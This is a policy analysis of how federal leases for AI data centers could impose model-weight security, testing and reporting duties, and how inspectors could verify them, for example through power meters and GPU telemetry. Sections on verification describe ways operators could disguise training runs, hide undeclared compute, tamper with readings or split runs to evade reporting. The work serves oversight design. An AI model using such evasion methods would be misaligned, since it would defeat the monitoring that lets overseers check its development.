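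The request's only sentence on reporting leaves the requirements to the final lease. Apart from the foreign-ownership disclosures, the request sets no continuing duty to report computing capacity, training runs or customers.

Neither the main terms nor the list of possible mandatory clauses mentions testing AI models. The department reserved the right to add any requirement needed for the lease to comply with its policies, so it could have adopted a testing policy later and then required testing. But a bidder reading the request would have had no reason to expect this.

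#### Power

Proposals were supposed to include new generation or a plan to support it elsewhere in the region. The department encouraged nuclear and geothermal power but did not require clean energy. It would also let a data center start on grid power and add generation later. This gave developers the early start that IFP had said they wanted most, but it meant the grid would have to power the data center until the new generation was ready.

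### Power for Army bases

The Army has offered land three times in 2026, and its main demand has shifted from rent to electricity. The first round opened in January with a notice, the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026). The trade outlet DefenseScoop reported that the notice covered four bases for 50-year terms, and that the Army wanted to "maximize [its] financial return".

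In March the Army picked the investment firm Carlyle for exclusive negotiations over about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for exclusive negotiations over about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) says the agreement is "not yet final" and that the companies would pay to build, run and eventually dismantle the data centers. The Army expected the first site to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and the second in 2029. Its statement mentions no duties concerning AI models.

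The second round, in June, sought power plants. In *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*, the U.S. Army described the round as a way to give important bases a secure and independent power supply.

The third round combines the two. On November 19 the Army invited proposals for nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, which were in the first round but produced no selection in March. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027. Cook gives the lease term as 25 years, half that of the first offer, with a possible extension.

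Under the Army's solicitation, a developer may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but proposals for a data center alone "will not be considered" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). If the grid fails, the plant must restore power to the base within one hour and sustain it for at least 14 days, according to J News Network. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports the 14-day requirement. The Army will consider technologies including gas turbines, fuel cells, nuclear reactors, and solar panels with a backup source. The project must not increase net water use.

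This access condition is demanding and unusually clear. The Army can test it by disconnecting a base from the grid and timing how long the base goes without power. The Army also knows what it is getting, because a base needs electricity whether or not there is an AI data center nearby. Trump's order similarly tells the Defense Department to lease land in support of its energy, workforce and mission needs.

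The Army's first choice for security is a hardened, isolated campus built to ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for facilities that handle highly classified information. Building to this standard would make it much harder for an intruder to reach the servers, but it could not by itself stop someone from stealing model weights over a network.

But J News Network describes the standard as a preference for data centers that handle Top Secret work. Large commercial AI facilities are the Army's second choice, and the reported target for them is an efficiency target, that total power use be no more than 1.15 times that of the computing equipment. The security standard is therefore tied to handling government secrets, and a company could propose a frontier training site without meeting it.

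The Air Force has its own leasing program and says its sites are mainly for commercial customers. Its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers* explains that the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees its own use of them. Any such use would need a separate agreement outside the lease, so the Air Force gets no access to a tenant's models in return for its land.

### The terms compared

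The Army column covers the November 2026 offer and relies on press accounts of the solicitation, which may leave out some terms.

| | Executive Order 14141 (revoked) | Oak Ridge request | Army offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight security** | Lease must require security standards that cover model weights | Security plan and continuing reviews, with no mention of weights | Preference for campuses built for Top Secret work; no duty on weights reported |
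| **Model testing** | Agreement with AISI on evaluations, with details left to negotiation | None | None reported |
| **Investor checks** | Reports on who finances the site and its models; a secretary can limit an investor | Majority US ownership, ban on listed entities, continuing reviews of foreign ties | None reported |
| **Government access to models** | Access for national-security work at market rates or better | None; bidders may offer computing time | None reported |
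| **Power supply** | New clean power that matches the site's use hour by hour | New generation of any type, on site or in the region; grid power allowed at first | Power plant on the base that can restore its supply within an hour and sustain it for 14 days |

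## What have others proposed to trade for faster power and permits?

Very different groups have proposed giving developers power and permits in exchange for very different promises. IFP published its plan for "Special Compute Zones" in early 2025, soon after Biden's order. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), released that July, gives the view of a company that would use the sites. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large tech companies, published *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. The strictest terms are in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI.

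| | Government gives | Developers owe | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Special Compute Zones** | Sites, loans, faster permits and priority for scarce equipment | Defenses against the most capable state hackers | Existing law, mainly the Defense Production Act |
| **Build AI in America** | Federal sites, faster permits, power lines and grid connections | The cost of new power lines; no duties on AI | Existing executive powers |
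| **AI Now's conditions** | Federal land and financial support | Renewable power and monthly reports; public ownership on federal land | New laws |
| **Moratorium Act** | An end to the ban on construction | Whatever the later laws require, including federal approval of AI products before release | The bill, then further laws |

### Five gigawatts in exchange for security

A Special Compute Zone would be a region where federal agencies help companies build AI clusters that each use at least 5 gigawatts, more electricity than any American nuclear plant produces. A cluster is a group of linked computers, sometimes in several data centers, that can work on the same training run. Five gigawatts would power about 1.15 million of Nvidia's current GPUs (about 230,000 per gigawatt), in data centers costing roughly $150 billion.

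The threshold matches the size of a 5-gigawatt supercomputer that, according to 2024 reports, Microsoft and OpenAI were planning for as early as 2028. But the largest site running in November 2026 used only about a fifth as much power for its computing equipment. Of the federal projects described above, only the 10-gigawatt proposal in Ohio would clearly qualify. A company that trained a frontier model on one gigawatt would get no help from the program and have no obligations under it.

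Much of the help would come through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct and finance production for national defense. Under Title I of the act, the president can order suppliers to fill some contracts before others. IFP proposes using this power for gas turbines, high-voltage transformers, switchgear, and the silicon steel in transformer cores. A developer could then get a turbine from a manufacturer that was sold out for years ahead, but another customer, possibly a utility that serves homes, would have to wait longer.

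Title III lets the government lend money to a project and agree to buy its output. IFP wanted to use it for small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants, which private lenders avoid because the risks are hard to estimate. A group of Utah utilities had agreed to buy 26% of the output of a plant designed by the reactor company NuScale. When costs rose, NuScale asked them to take 80% at a price about 50% higher, and the deal collapsed. IFP thought a federal lender could take on some of that risk.

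IFP also hoped to use Title III to speed up permits. The act allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and IFP argued that this might let agencies shorten or waive environmental reviews, or even override local zoning. IFP conceded that this would break with current practice. Projects under the act have had environmental reviews so far, and federal regulations require them. IFP expected judges to defer to the government on national security, but planning a $150 billion project around that reading of the law would be risky for a developer.

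A more modest proposal was to exempt design work and the purchase of materials from environmental review, so that federal loans could pay for them while the review of the whole project continued. Developers must now pay for these steps up front, and a proposed nuclear plant can need hundreds of millions of dollars before the first federal loan payment arrives.

In return, the companies that build, operate and use the data centers would have to invest enough in security to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and coordinate their defenses with the government. At a site like Abilene, IFP's terms would therefore have bound both OpenAI and Oracle, while Biden's evaluation term might not have bound both.

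*Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan by IFP's Tim Fist on rebuilding.tech, would also place obligations on the government. Federal agencies would write better security specifications and help design the data centers.

Neither version requires companies to let anyone test their models for dangerous abilities. A company could meet every condition and still release a model that helps customers build biological weapons.

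IFP cited precedents for attaching security conditions to federal support. In 2009 the Energy Department required every recipient of its smart-grid grants to adopt a cybersecurity plan. More recent grants for grid resilience and subsidies for chip factories also came with security terms. But these conditions were all attached to money, which IFP observed the big computing companies already have plenty of. The precedents are therefore a weaker guide to what government may ask of a company that only wants its permit sooner.

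### Do AI companies spend too little on security?

IFP justifies the security duty by the market failure described earlier. The public bears much of the harm from a theft, and a company falls behind its rivals if it alone pays for strong defenses. To use invented figures, suppose strong defenses would cost a company $3 billion and reduce the chance that a foreign government steals its model by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the defenses would save it $2 billion on average, so a sensible company would not buy them. If the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to the public, the defenses would be worth $6 billion to the country, more than they cost. Federal help worth a little over $1 billion to the company would change its decision.

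The RAND report that IFP cited points to underspending, but the evidence for its cause is weaker, and competition is only one possible explanation. IFP named both cost and expertise as problems, and wrote that private companies generally don't know enough to stop the best attackers without help from intelligence agencies. To the extent that expertise is the obstacle, the government could offer its help without asking for anything in return. It needs to trade energy for security only to the extent that companies know what to do but find it too expensive.

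There is some evidence that competition matters. The Moratorium Act's findings cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. This is the reasoning IFP describes, although Hassabis was talking about pausing rather than security. An executive also risks little by offering to stop if everyone else does.

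Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence on whether a leading company can bear the burden of caution alone. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay in an essay, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The essay has a section on voluntary steps the company had taken, and if the delay was one of them, a leading company can bear some of that burden alone. But a company can end a delay whenever it likes, while defenses against a foreign intelligence service require money and time for as long as the model is worth stealing. The essay also called for legislation, which would put similar burdens on Anthropic's rivals.

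IFP did not estimate what the defenses would cost or how much they would slow a company down. Without those estimates, it is hard to know whether a faster permit is enough to offset the cost and delay. The permit might also be worth far more than the defenses require, in which case the public would be giving up something valuable to get companies to protect their own property.

Even if IFP is right about the cause, its remedy works only on companies that want the help. A rival with private land and its own turbines could keep its advantage. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has also offered permitting help to large projects without asking for security in return. A law covering every frontier developer would address the problem more directly, but a president could start IFP's plan without Congress.

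Foreign competitors wouldn't be bound either, but this matters less for security requirements than for safety testing. A Chinese developer that can't steal an American model has to train its own, so good security can preserve an American company's lead even while it slows the company down. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't hold back foreign rivals in the same way.

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) adopted part of IFP's security agenda but doesn't make federal land or faster permits depend on meeting security standards. Published on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST were to lead the work. The standards are meant for data centers where the military and intelligence agencies use AI on sensitive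 data, and those sites must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

For commercial developers, the plan offers collaboration on security, along with rules to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure. An agency could still copy the new standards into a lease, which would improve on the "existing standards" in the Oak Ridge request.

The administration was willing to use federal money as leverage over AI policy, but to discourage regulation rather than add safety obligations. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It also told the Commerce Department to remove "extraneous policy requirements" from its support for chip factories.

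### Two proposals that leave out the models

Anthropic wanted much the same help as IFP did. It estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, including 20 to 25 for training frontier models. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028.

To build them in time, Anthropic proposed leasing Defense and Energy Department land in the West, near other federal land that could hold solar farms or geothermal plants. Building on federal land would avoid state and local zoning, which Anthropic called one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. The Energy Department could also use its authority to partner in transmission projects, which may spare the lines from state approval. Anthropic hoped these and other changes would cut the wait to connect new power plants from 4–6 years to 2–3 years.

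Anthropic suggested that the president could, as a last resort, use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect the power that frontier training sites needed. It acknowledged that this would be difficult politically and in practice. IFP had proposed using the same part of the act to get turbines sooner.

Anthropic's report attaches no AI security, reporting or testing duty to any of this help, so the government could force a utility to serve a company's training site without asking how the company protected its models. The closest equivalents in the report are about electricity. Developers rather than other customers would pay for new transmission lines, and a company could connect sooner by agreeing to use less power on days of peak demand. Large grid customers might have to report spare capacity at their connections. The cybersecurity rules the report recommends are for imported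 power equipment.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed requiring frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose results and incidents. It didn't tie those duties to infrastructure. A good argument for keeping them separate is that a rule for every frontier developer doesn't penalize the ones that build on federal land. The drawback is that a company can get its power years before Congress passes any such rule.

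The AI Now Institute would prefer to ban data centers from public land. If they are allowed on federal land, it proposes conditions that few commercial developers could accept. Public research institutions would have to own and run the data centers, which could not do work for the defense industry, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. The clean-power requirement is stricter than Biden's. Electricity would have to come from new renewable sources at every hour, with no nuclear power and no diesel backup generators.

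AI Now proposes separate conditions for private companies that receive federal support, including those that qualify under Trump's permitting order. They would have to pay the full cost of their power supply. No executive of a company that builds, finances or operates the data center could earn more than $5 million until Congress passed comprehensive protections against harms from data centers. If a company broke the terms, the government would automatically claw back benefits in proportion to the breach. Officials would have to check compliance against independent records, such as audited utility bills, and couldn't rely on the company's own word.

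The reporting conditions are the most useful part for AI oversight. Before a data center opened, its developer would have to list every company involved, including the end users and ultimate owners, in a public database. Officials would then know which AI company was using the site, which they might not have learned from the Oak Ridge request. Companies would report power and water use every month, and a company that failed to disclose could lose its permit.

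AI Now's terms don't cover tests for dangerous abilities or the theft of model weights. The limits on research at federal sites do control what the computers are used for, which the leasing agencies haven't tried to do. But the limits depend on a project's purpose, so a medical research model that could also help someone design a pathogen would satisfy them.

Both lists depend on Congress. It has broad power over federal land and can attach conditions to federal money, so the main obstacle is getting enough votes.

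### A ban until Congress acts

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* as S. 4214 in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June with the same operative terms (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The ban would start on the day the act became law and would cover new projects, upgrades, and projects already under construction.

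The bill covers any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any data center above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack. Twenty megawatts is enough for about 4,600 of Nvidia's current GPUs, and one of Nvidia's current racks can draw more than ten times the 20-kilowatt threshold. The bill applies regardless of who owns the land or where the power comes from, so a developer that bought a private site and its own turbines would still be covered.

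The ban would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- the economic gains from AI and robotics benefit workers, including through policies to prevent job losses
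- new or upgraded data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The approval requirement is a much stronger safety condition than the evaluation agreement in Biden's order, which gave AISI no power to block a release. The bill leaves the choice of agency, the tests it should run and the definition of a product to the later laws.

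The condition also has gaps. It applies at release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. The required laws don't have to protect model weights from theft. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could keep training new models on the computers they already had.

The bill is an unusual trade because no single developer can meet its terms. A company that submitted all its models for testing and met every local demand still couldn't build until Congress acted. The ban would give the whole industry a reason to lobby for new AI laws, but it wouldn't reward a careful company over a careless one. Even if Congress had already settled the rules on AI safety, the industry would still have to wait for agreement on jobs, wages and the climate.

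The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, energy and water use, noise and labor. The reports wouldn't have to cover training runs or computing capacity. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check compliance, and could make future permits depend on following the act.

To keep companies from moving their projects abroad, the bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Because the required laws cover so much, the ban would probably apply to most US allies at first.

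When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). Democrats have since won control of both chambers from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill, but that the White House might not welcome it. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the moratorium's supporters would have to reintroduce theirs.

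### Safety duties without a trade

Two efforts in late 2026 sought safety duties from AI developers directly. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

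These proposed duties would come from a law that binds frontier developers, so the government could enforce them without withholding a site or a grid connection. They would apply even to companies that train models on private land, and they would cover the period before release, which the Moratorium Act's approval rule does not. If Congress passed such a law, there would be much less reason to put safety terms in leases.

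The White House accord of September 29 took effect without Congress, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with Trump. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page pledge, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as its subjects. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agreed standards include independent audits and protections against unintended system access. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

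That day, Trump also supported building data centers quickly despite local concerns, according to The Straits Times. But under the reported commitments, that support doesn't depend on the audits, and a company that skipped its audit wouldn't lose a permit or a site.

OpenAI, one of the six signatories, was a candidate to lease the federally owned campus in Ohio, and the administration could have made an outside audit a condition of that lease.

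## Which safety and security duties can be checked at a data center?

A duty in a lease is of little use unless the agency can tell whether the company has met it. Inspectors can count guards and read visitor logs, but they can't tell from inspecting a server hall whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The table sorts possible duties by the evidence an inspector could get.

| Duty | What an inspector can check | What stays uncertain |
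|---|---|---|
| Guard the site and screen staff | Fences, guards, visitor logs, personnel records | Whether a screened employee works for a foreign government |
| Protect the network and the weights | Settings, access logs, results of test attacks | Whether an attacker knows a way in that nobody else has found |
| Report power use and computing capacity | Meter readings, chip inventories | What the chips were computing |
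| Report tenants and investors | Contracts, invoices, ownership records | Owners who hide behind other companies |
| Submit models to outside testing | Dates of access, test reports | Whether the company has an untested model elsewhere |
| Report security incidents | Time between discovery and report | Incidents that nobody noticed or admitted |
| Limit training | Whether the chips appear to be training | The total amount of computing and its purpose |

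### Security

Security duties are the easiest to audit because much of the evidence is in the building, but the agency needs a right to see it. Under the Oak Ridge request, the U.S. Department of Energy could enter the leased land at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. A right to enter the land does not by itself let the agency read the tenant's access logs, so a lease should grant both rights. Agencies are used to asking for such access as customers, and Doran and colleagues note that federal contracts to use a data center typically include security controls, incident reporting and audit rights.

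An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs), drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centers, logged visitors, weights kept only on servers |
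| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Sweeps for hidden devices, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

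Inspectors can test some of these measures directly. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so if the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy each terabyte. An inspector can check the limit by trying to send out a large file. The limit's benefit is harder to judge. Some of RAND's experts thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

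The experts disagreed more at the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor can therefore confirm that a site has the measures on the SL4 list, but not that they would keep out a foreign intelligence service. RAND warned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

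Leading developers appear to be at about SL3. The 2026 article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to that level, which is not designed to stop nation-states. In *Security*, an undated talk from the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates, and the speaker noted that no company states its level publicly.

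*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes an incident that a site inspection would probably have missed and that better physical security at a data center would not have prevented. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day Anthropic began a limited release.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. There is now a standard to build toward, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier labs and government partners. It lists the controls that SL5 requires beyond those in NIST SP 800-53, the government's general catalog of security controls, so an auditor who knows the catalog has to learn only the additions.

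The methods for auditing AI companies are less developed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society on what the field most needed, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. The paper discloses that Irregular, a company that sells such audits, helped design the study and employs several of its authors. Still, an agency that wants to put an audit into a lease next year would have to rely on these less developed methods.

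The agency could leave the auditing to another body. A separate RAND report outlines several models, including a government-enforced regime, a federal program that authorizes developers for government use, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A lease could require certification under any of these models.

### The standards proposed for federal sites

Today, an agency could require standards like those on IFP's list for AI data centers. One standard on the list is Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Defense Department uses to verify that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Level 3 is meant for the most sensitive of this information, which state-backed hackers might target. An agency can easily check whether a company holds the certificate.

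Another is the "Optimal" level of the Zero Trust Maturity Model from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On a zero-trust network, being inside the network doesn't make a user or device trusted. At the Optimal level, monitoring is automated and people can reach only the data and software they need for the task at hand. An engineer who repairs cooling pumps couldn't reach the model weights, and neither could anyone who stole the engineer's password.

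The list also includes FedRAMP High (the high-impact cloud standards that Biden's order used) and NIST standards for writing secure software and protecting sensitive data in hardware.

RAND's security levels show roughly how much protection these standards provide. RAND lists CMMC Level 3 among the measures for SL3 and FedRAMP High among those for SL4. It assigns CISA's four zero-trust stages, from "Traditional" to "Optimal", to SL1 through SL4 in order. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information. A company that met every standard on IFP's list would therefore have some of the measures for SL3 and SL4 but would still lack many others.

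### What a power meter shows

Reporting duties are harder to check than security duties because the company usually holds the records. Electricity use is an exception because an agency can install its own meter, and a company can't run a large cluster without drawing power.

In a hypothetical example, the operator of a one-gigawatt site with about 230,000 GPUs reports that it only runs finished models for customers. Through February, the meter shows an average load of 600 megawatts, higher in the afternoon and lower at night. On March 1, the load rises to 950 megawatts and stays there day and night for 90 days.

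The inspector now knows the scale of the activity. A load of 950 megawatts can run about 220,000 of the GPUs at full power, and over 90 days it totals about 2.05 million megawatt-hours. The inspector also knows the timing, and can ask why the operator's reports don't include a change on March 1.

A steady electrical load could come from training a model or from customers who run large jobs overnight. Even if it comes from training, the meter can't show how many models the company trained, or whether they write computer code or forecast the weather. Electricity use doesn't measure danger either, since a harmless model can take more electricity to train than a dangerous one.

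The agency would also need to put the meter on the supply to the server halls, because a meter on the grid connection would not measure power from any gas turbines on site.

An ordinary billing meter is too slow to tell training from other uses. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU workloads, found that a single average, median or peak power figure is not enough to characterize a workload. The useful information is in how power changes from second to second. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause about once a second to exchange results, and power drops during each pause. When a finished model answers customers, requests arrive at different times, so power does not rise and fall in a regular pattern.

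Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model caused swings of tens of megawatts in the data center's power draw, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At the one-gigawatt site, the racks draw about 797 megawatts. If one training run used them all and power fell by a typical 30% in each pause, the load would drop by about 240 megawatts roughly every second.

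*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this beat. The beat speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% at one.

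Even a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at a compliant site, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings over a whole day, which cut false alarms to about one or two per thousand compliant sites. An operator can try to disguise training, but in small-scale tests the most effective disguises needed roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result.

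This evidence is limited because the power data came from a simulation. Companies keep measurements from whole facilities private. Other work, including large batches of jobs on finished models, can produce a similar rhythm in power use. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask the operator for records, but it doesn't prove that the company broke a rule.

Grid rules might also make power monitoring harder. A site that trains large models may need batteries to smooth out its power swings and stay within limits like the Southwest Power Pool's on how fast a large load may change its draw. A meter on the grid side of the batteries could then miss those swings. Putting the meter between the batteries and the servers would help.

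Measurements closer to the chips give more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. From the current alone, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, though they tested only one chip. An inspector would need physical access to attach the probes, so at a site with 230,000 GPUs the method would suit spot checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared.

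GPUs also have built-in sensors for power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method adds almost no overhead, but it fails if someone tampers with the readings, and the hardware's owner is well placed to do that.

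### How much computing took place?

Some reporting duties depend on the number of calculations in a training run. Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A power meter is poor at checking such a figure, for a reason that is easiest to see in the basic equation:

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

Here *P* is the power the site draws, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P*₀ is the power that goes to cooling, idle chips and other overhead. The meter measures only *P*. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the inspector can't calculate *F* from *P*. A megawatt supports 10¹⁸ operations a second at one picojoule per operation, but only half as many at two picojoules.

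*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work a machine could do without its power record looking suspicious. Based on measurements from Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the theoretical maximum is 116% of what the machine could do in the same time in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because other formats run faster. The paper also identifies a practical schedule that could hide at least 41%.

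The ceiling fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which let the inspector rerun the declared work and measure its power use. That requires access to the company's code and data, which is far more intrusive than a meter. An agency that wants reports based on operation counts has to ask for this access or rely mostly on the company's word.

### Duties on the model itself

An agency can check that a company submitted a model for outside testing without sending anyone to the data center, because the testers know when they got access and what they were allowed to try. Some companies already work with outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly for its varied work with external testers. It gives three other companies failing grades for safety overall, so a testing duty would probably demand more of some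 tenants than of others. A completed test doesn't prove that the model is safe, and the agency would need to decide separately what should happen after a bad result.

It is easy to check whether incident reports arrive on time but hard to check whether they are complete. A lease might require a company to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it. RAND found that the most sophisticated intruders usually go undetected for years, so a company could meet that deadline long after the theft. Requiring the company to keep access logs and let an auditor search them would at least make intrusions harder to overlook or conceal.

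Limits on training are the least promising of these duties to check at a single site. A lease could ban frontier training, and a fast power meter could give some warning of a breach. A cap on the size of a run is harder to enforce because the meter can't measure total computing. The developer might also split a run between the federal site and private ones. Rahman and Tajdari describe a similar tactic, in which a company spreads training across several cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold. To catch this, each provider must recognize training on its own chips, and someone must combine the reports.

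### The landlord-tenant problem

The company that signs the lease may not be the one that develops the AI, just as Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene. The Federal Register text of Biden's order allowed this by barring the leasing rules from requiring the same company to own and operate the infrastructure.

This division affects security as well as testing. The landlord controls the guards, the doors and perhaps the servers, while the developer decides which of its employees can access the model weights. At a site like Abilene, a CMMC certificate for Oracle would not cover OpenAI's staff accounts. An auditor who inspected only the leaseholder could therefore pass the site without checking the easiest way to reach the weights.

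If the developer is bound to these duties only by its contract with the leaseholder, the agency may have to rely on the leaseholder to enforce them against its own best customer. It would be better to require the developer to sign an agreement with the agency before using the site.

The landlord can still help with verification. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud tenant controls its software but not the underlying hardware, so it can't easily falsify the readings the landlord takes from the chips. The landlord could report how many chips each tenant used and whether the chips appeared to be used for training. But the landlord would have a commercial reason to be lenient with a large tenant, so the agency would also want its own meter.

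### The portability problem

A model is a file, so a developer can copy it off the site where it was trained. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The developer can train a model on federal land, move it to a private data center and serve customers from there. If the lease covers only what happens on the site, its duties don't apply to the copy in the private data center.

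This matters most for security. RAND warns that thieves can still get a model's weights from a less secure copy, even if every other copy is well defended. An SL4 site therefore offers little protection if the developer keeps a second copy at SL2. The lease can require equal protection for every copy, as Biden's order seems to have done, but the agency's right to inspect its own land doesn't extend to a private building in another state, so the developer would have to agree to inspections there as well.

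A model's portability is less of a problem for testing, because every exact copy has the same abilities. One test covers all the copies, at least until the developer trains the model further.

Knowledge of training techniques is even harder to contain than model weights. A leaked technique could help a rival build a similar model without stealing the original. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that these techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. Site security can do little to stop employees from sharing what they know elsewhere.

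### A vague duty rewritten

The AISI memorandum in Biden's order amounted to a promise to cooperate on evaluations, which an inspector could hardly check. A lease clause with the same aim could read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

> (1) The Tenant may not let any company train an AI model on more than 10,000 GPUs at the Site until that company (the Developer) has signed this clause with the Department. (2) At least 30 days before the Developer first uses the model for anything except testing, at the Site or elsewhere, the Developer must give CAISI access to it, including a version without safeguards. (3) By the same deadline, the Developer must send the Department a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and CAISI's confirmation that its access works. If CAISI does not reply within five days of a request for confirmation, the Developer may send proof of the request instead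 of the confirmation. (4) If the Developer misses the deadline or uses a different model from the one it submitted, the Tenant must stop supplying the Developer with computing capacity at the Site until CAISI has had 30 days' access to the model in use.

The first paragraph addresses the landlord-tenant problem by naming the company that has the model. It also has the landlord check for a signature before assigning the chips, which the landlord is able to do. Ten thousand GPUs would use about 43 megawatts at the one-gigawatt site, so small experiments would not trigger the clause. The landlord's records would show which jobs triggered it.

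A duty to "cooperate" has no due date. This duty has a deadline of 30 days before the model's first real use, which gives CAISI time to find problems before then. An inspector can check compliance by comparing two dates. First use includes use by the company's own staff, so a developer could not avoid testing by keeping a powerful model internal. The words "or elsewhere" also prevent it from avoiding the duty by moving the model.

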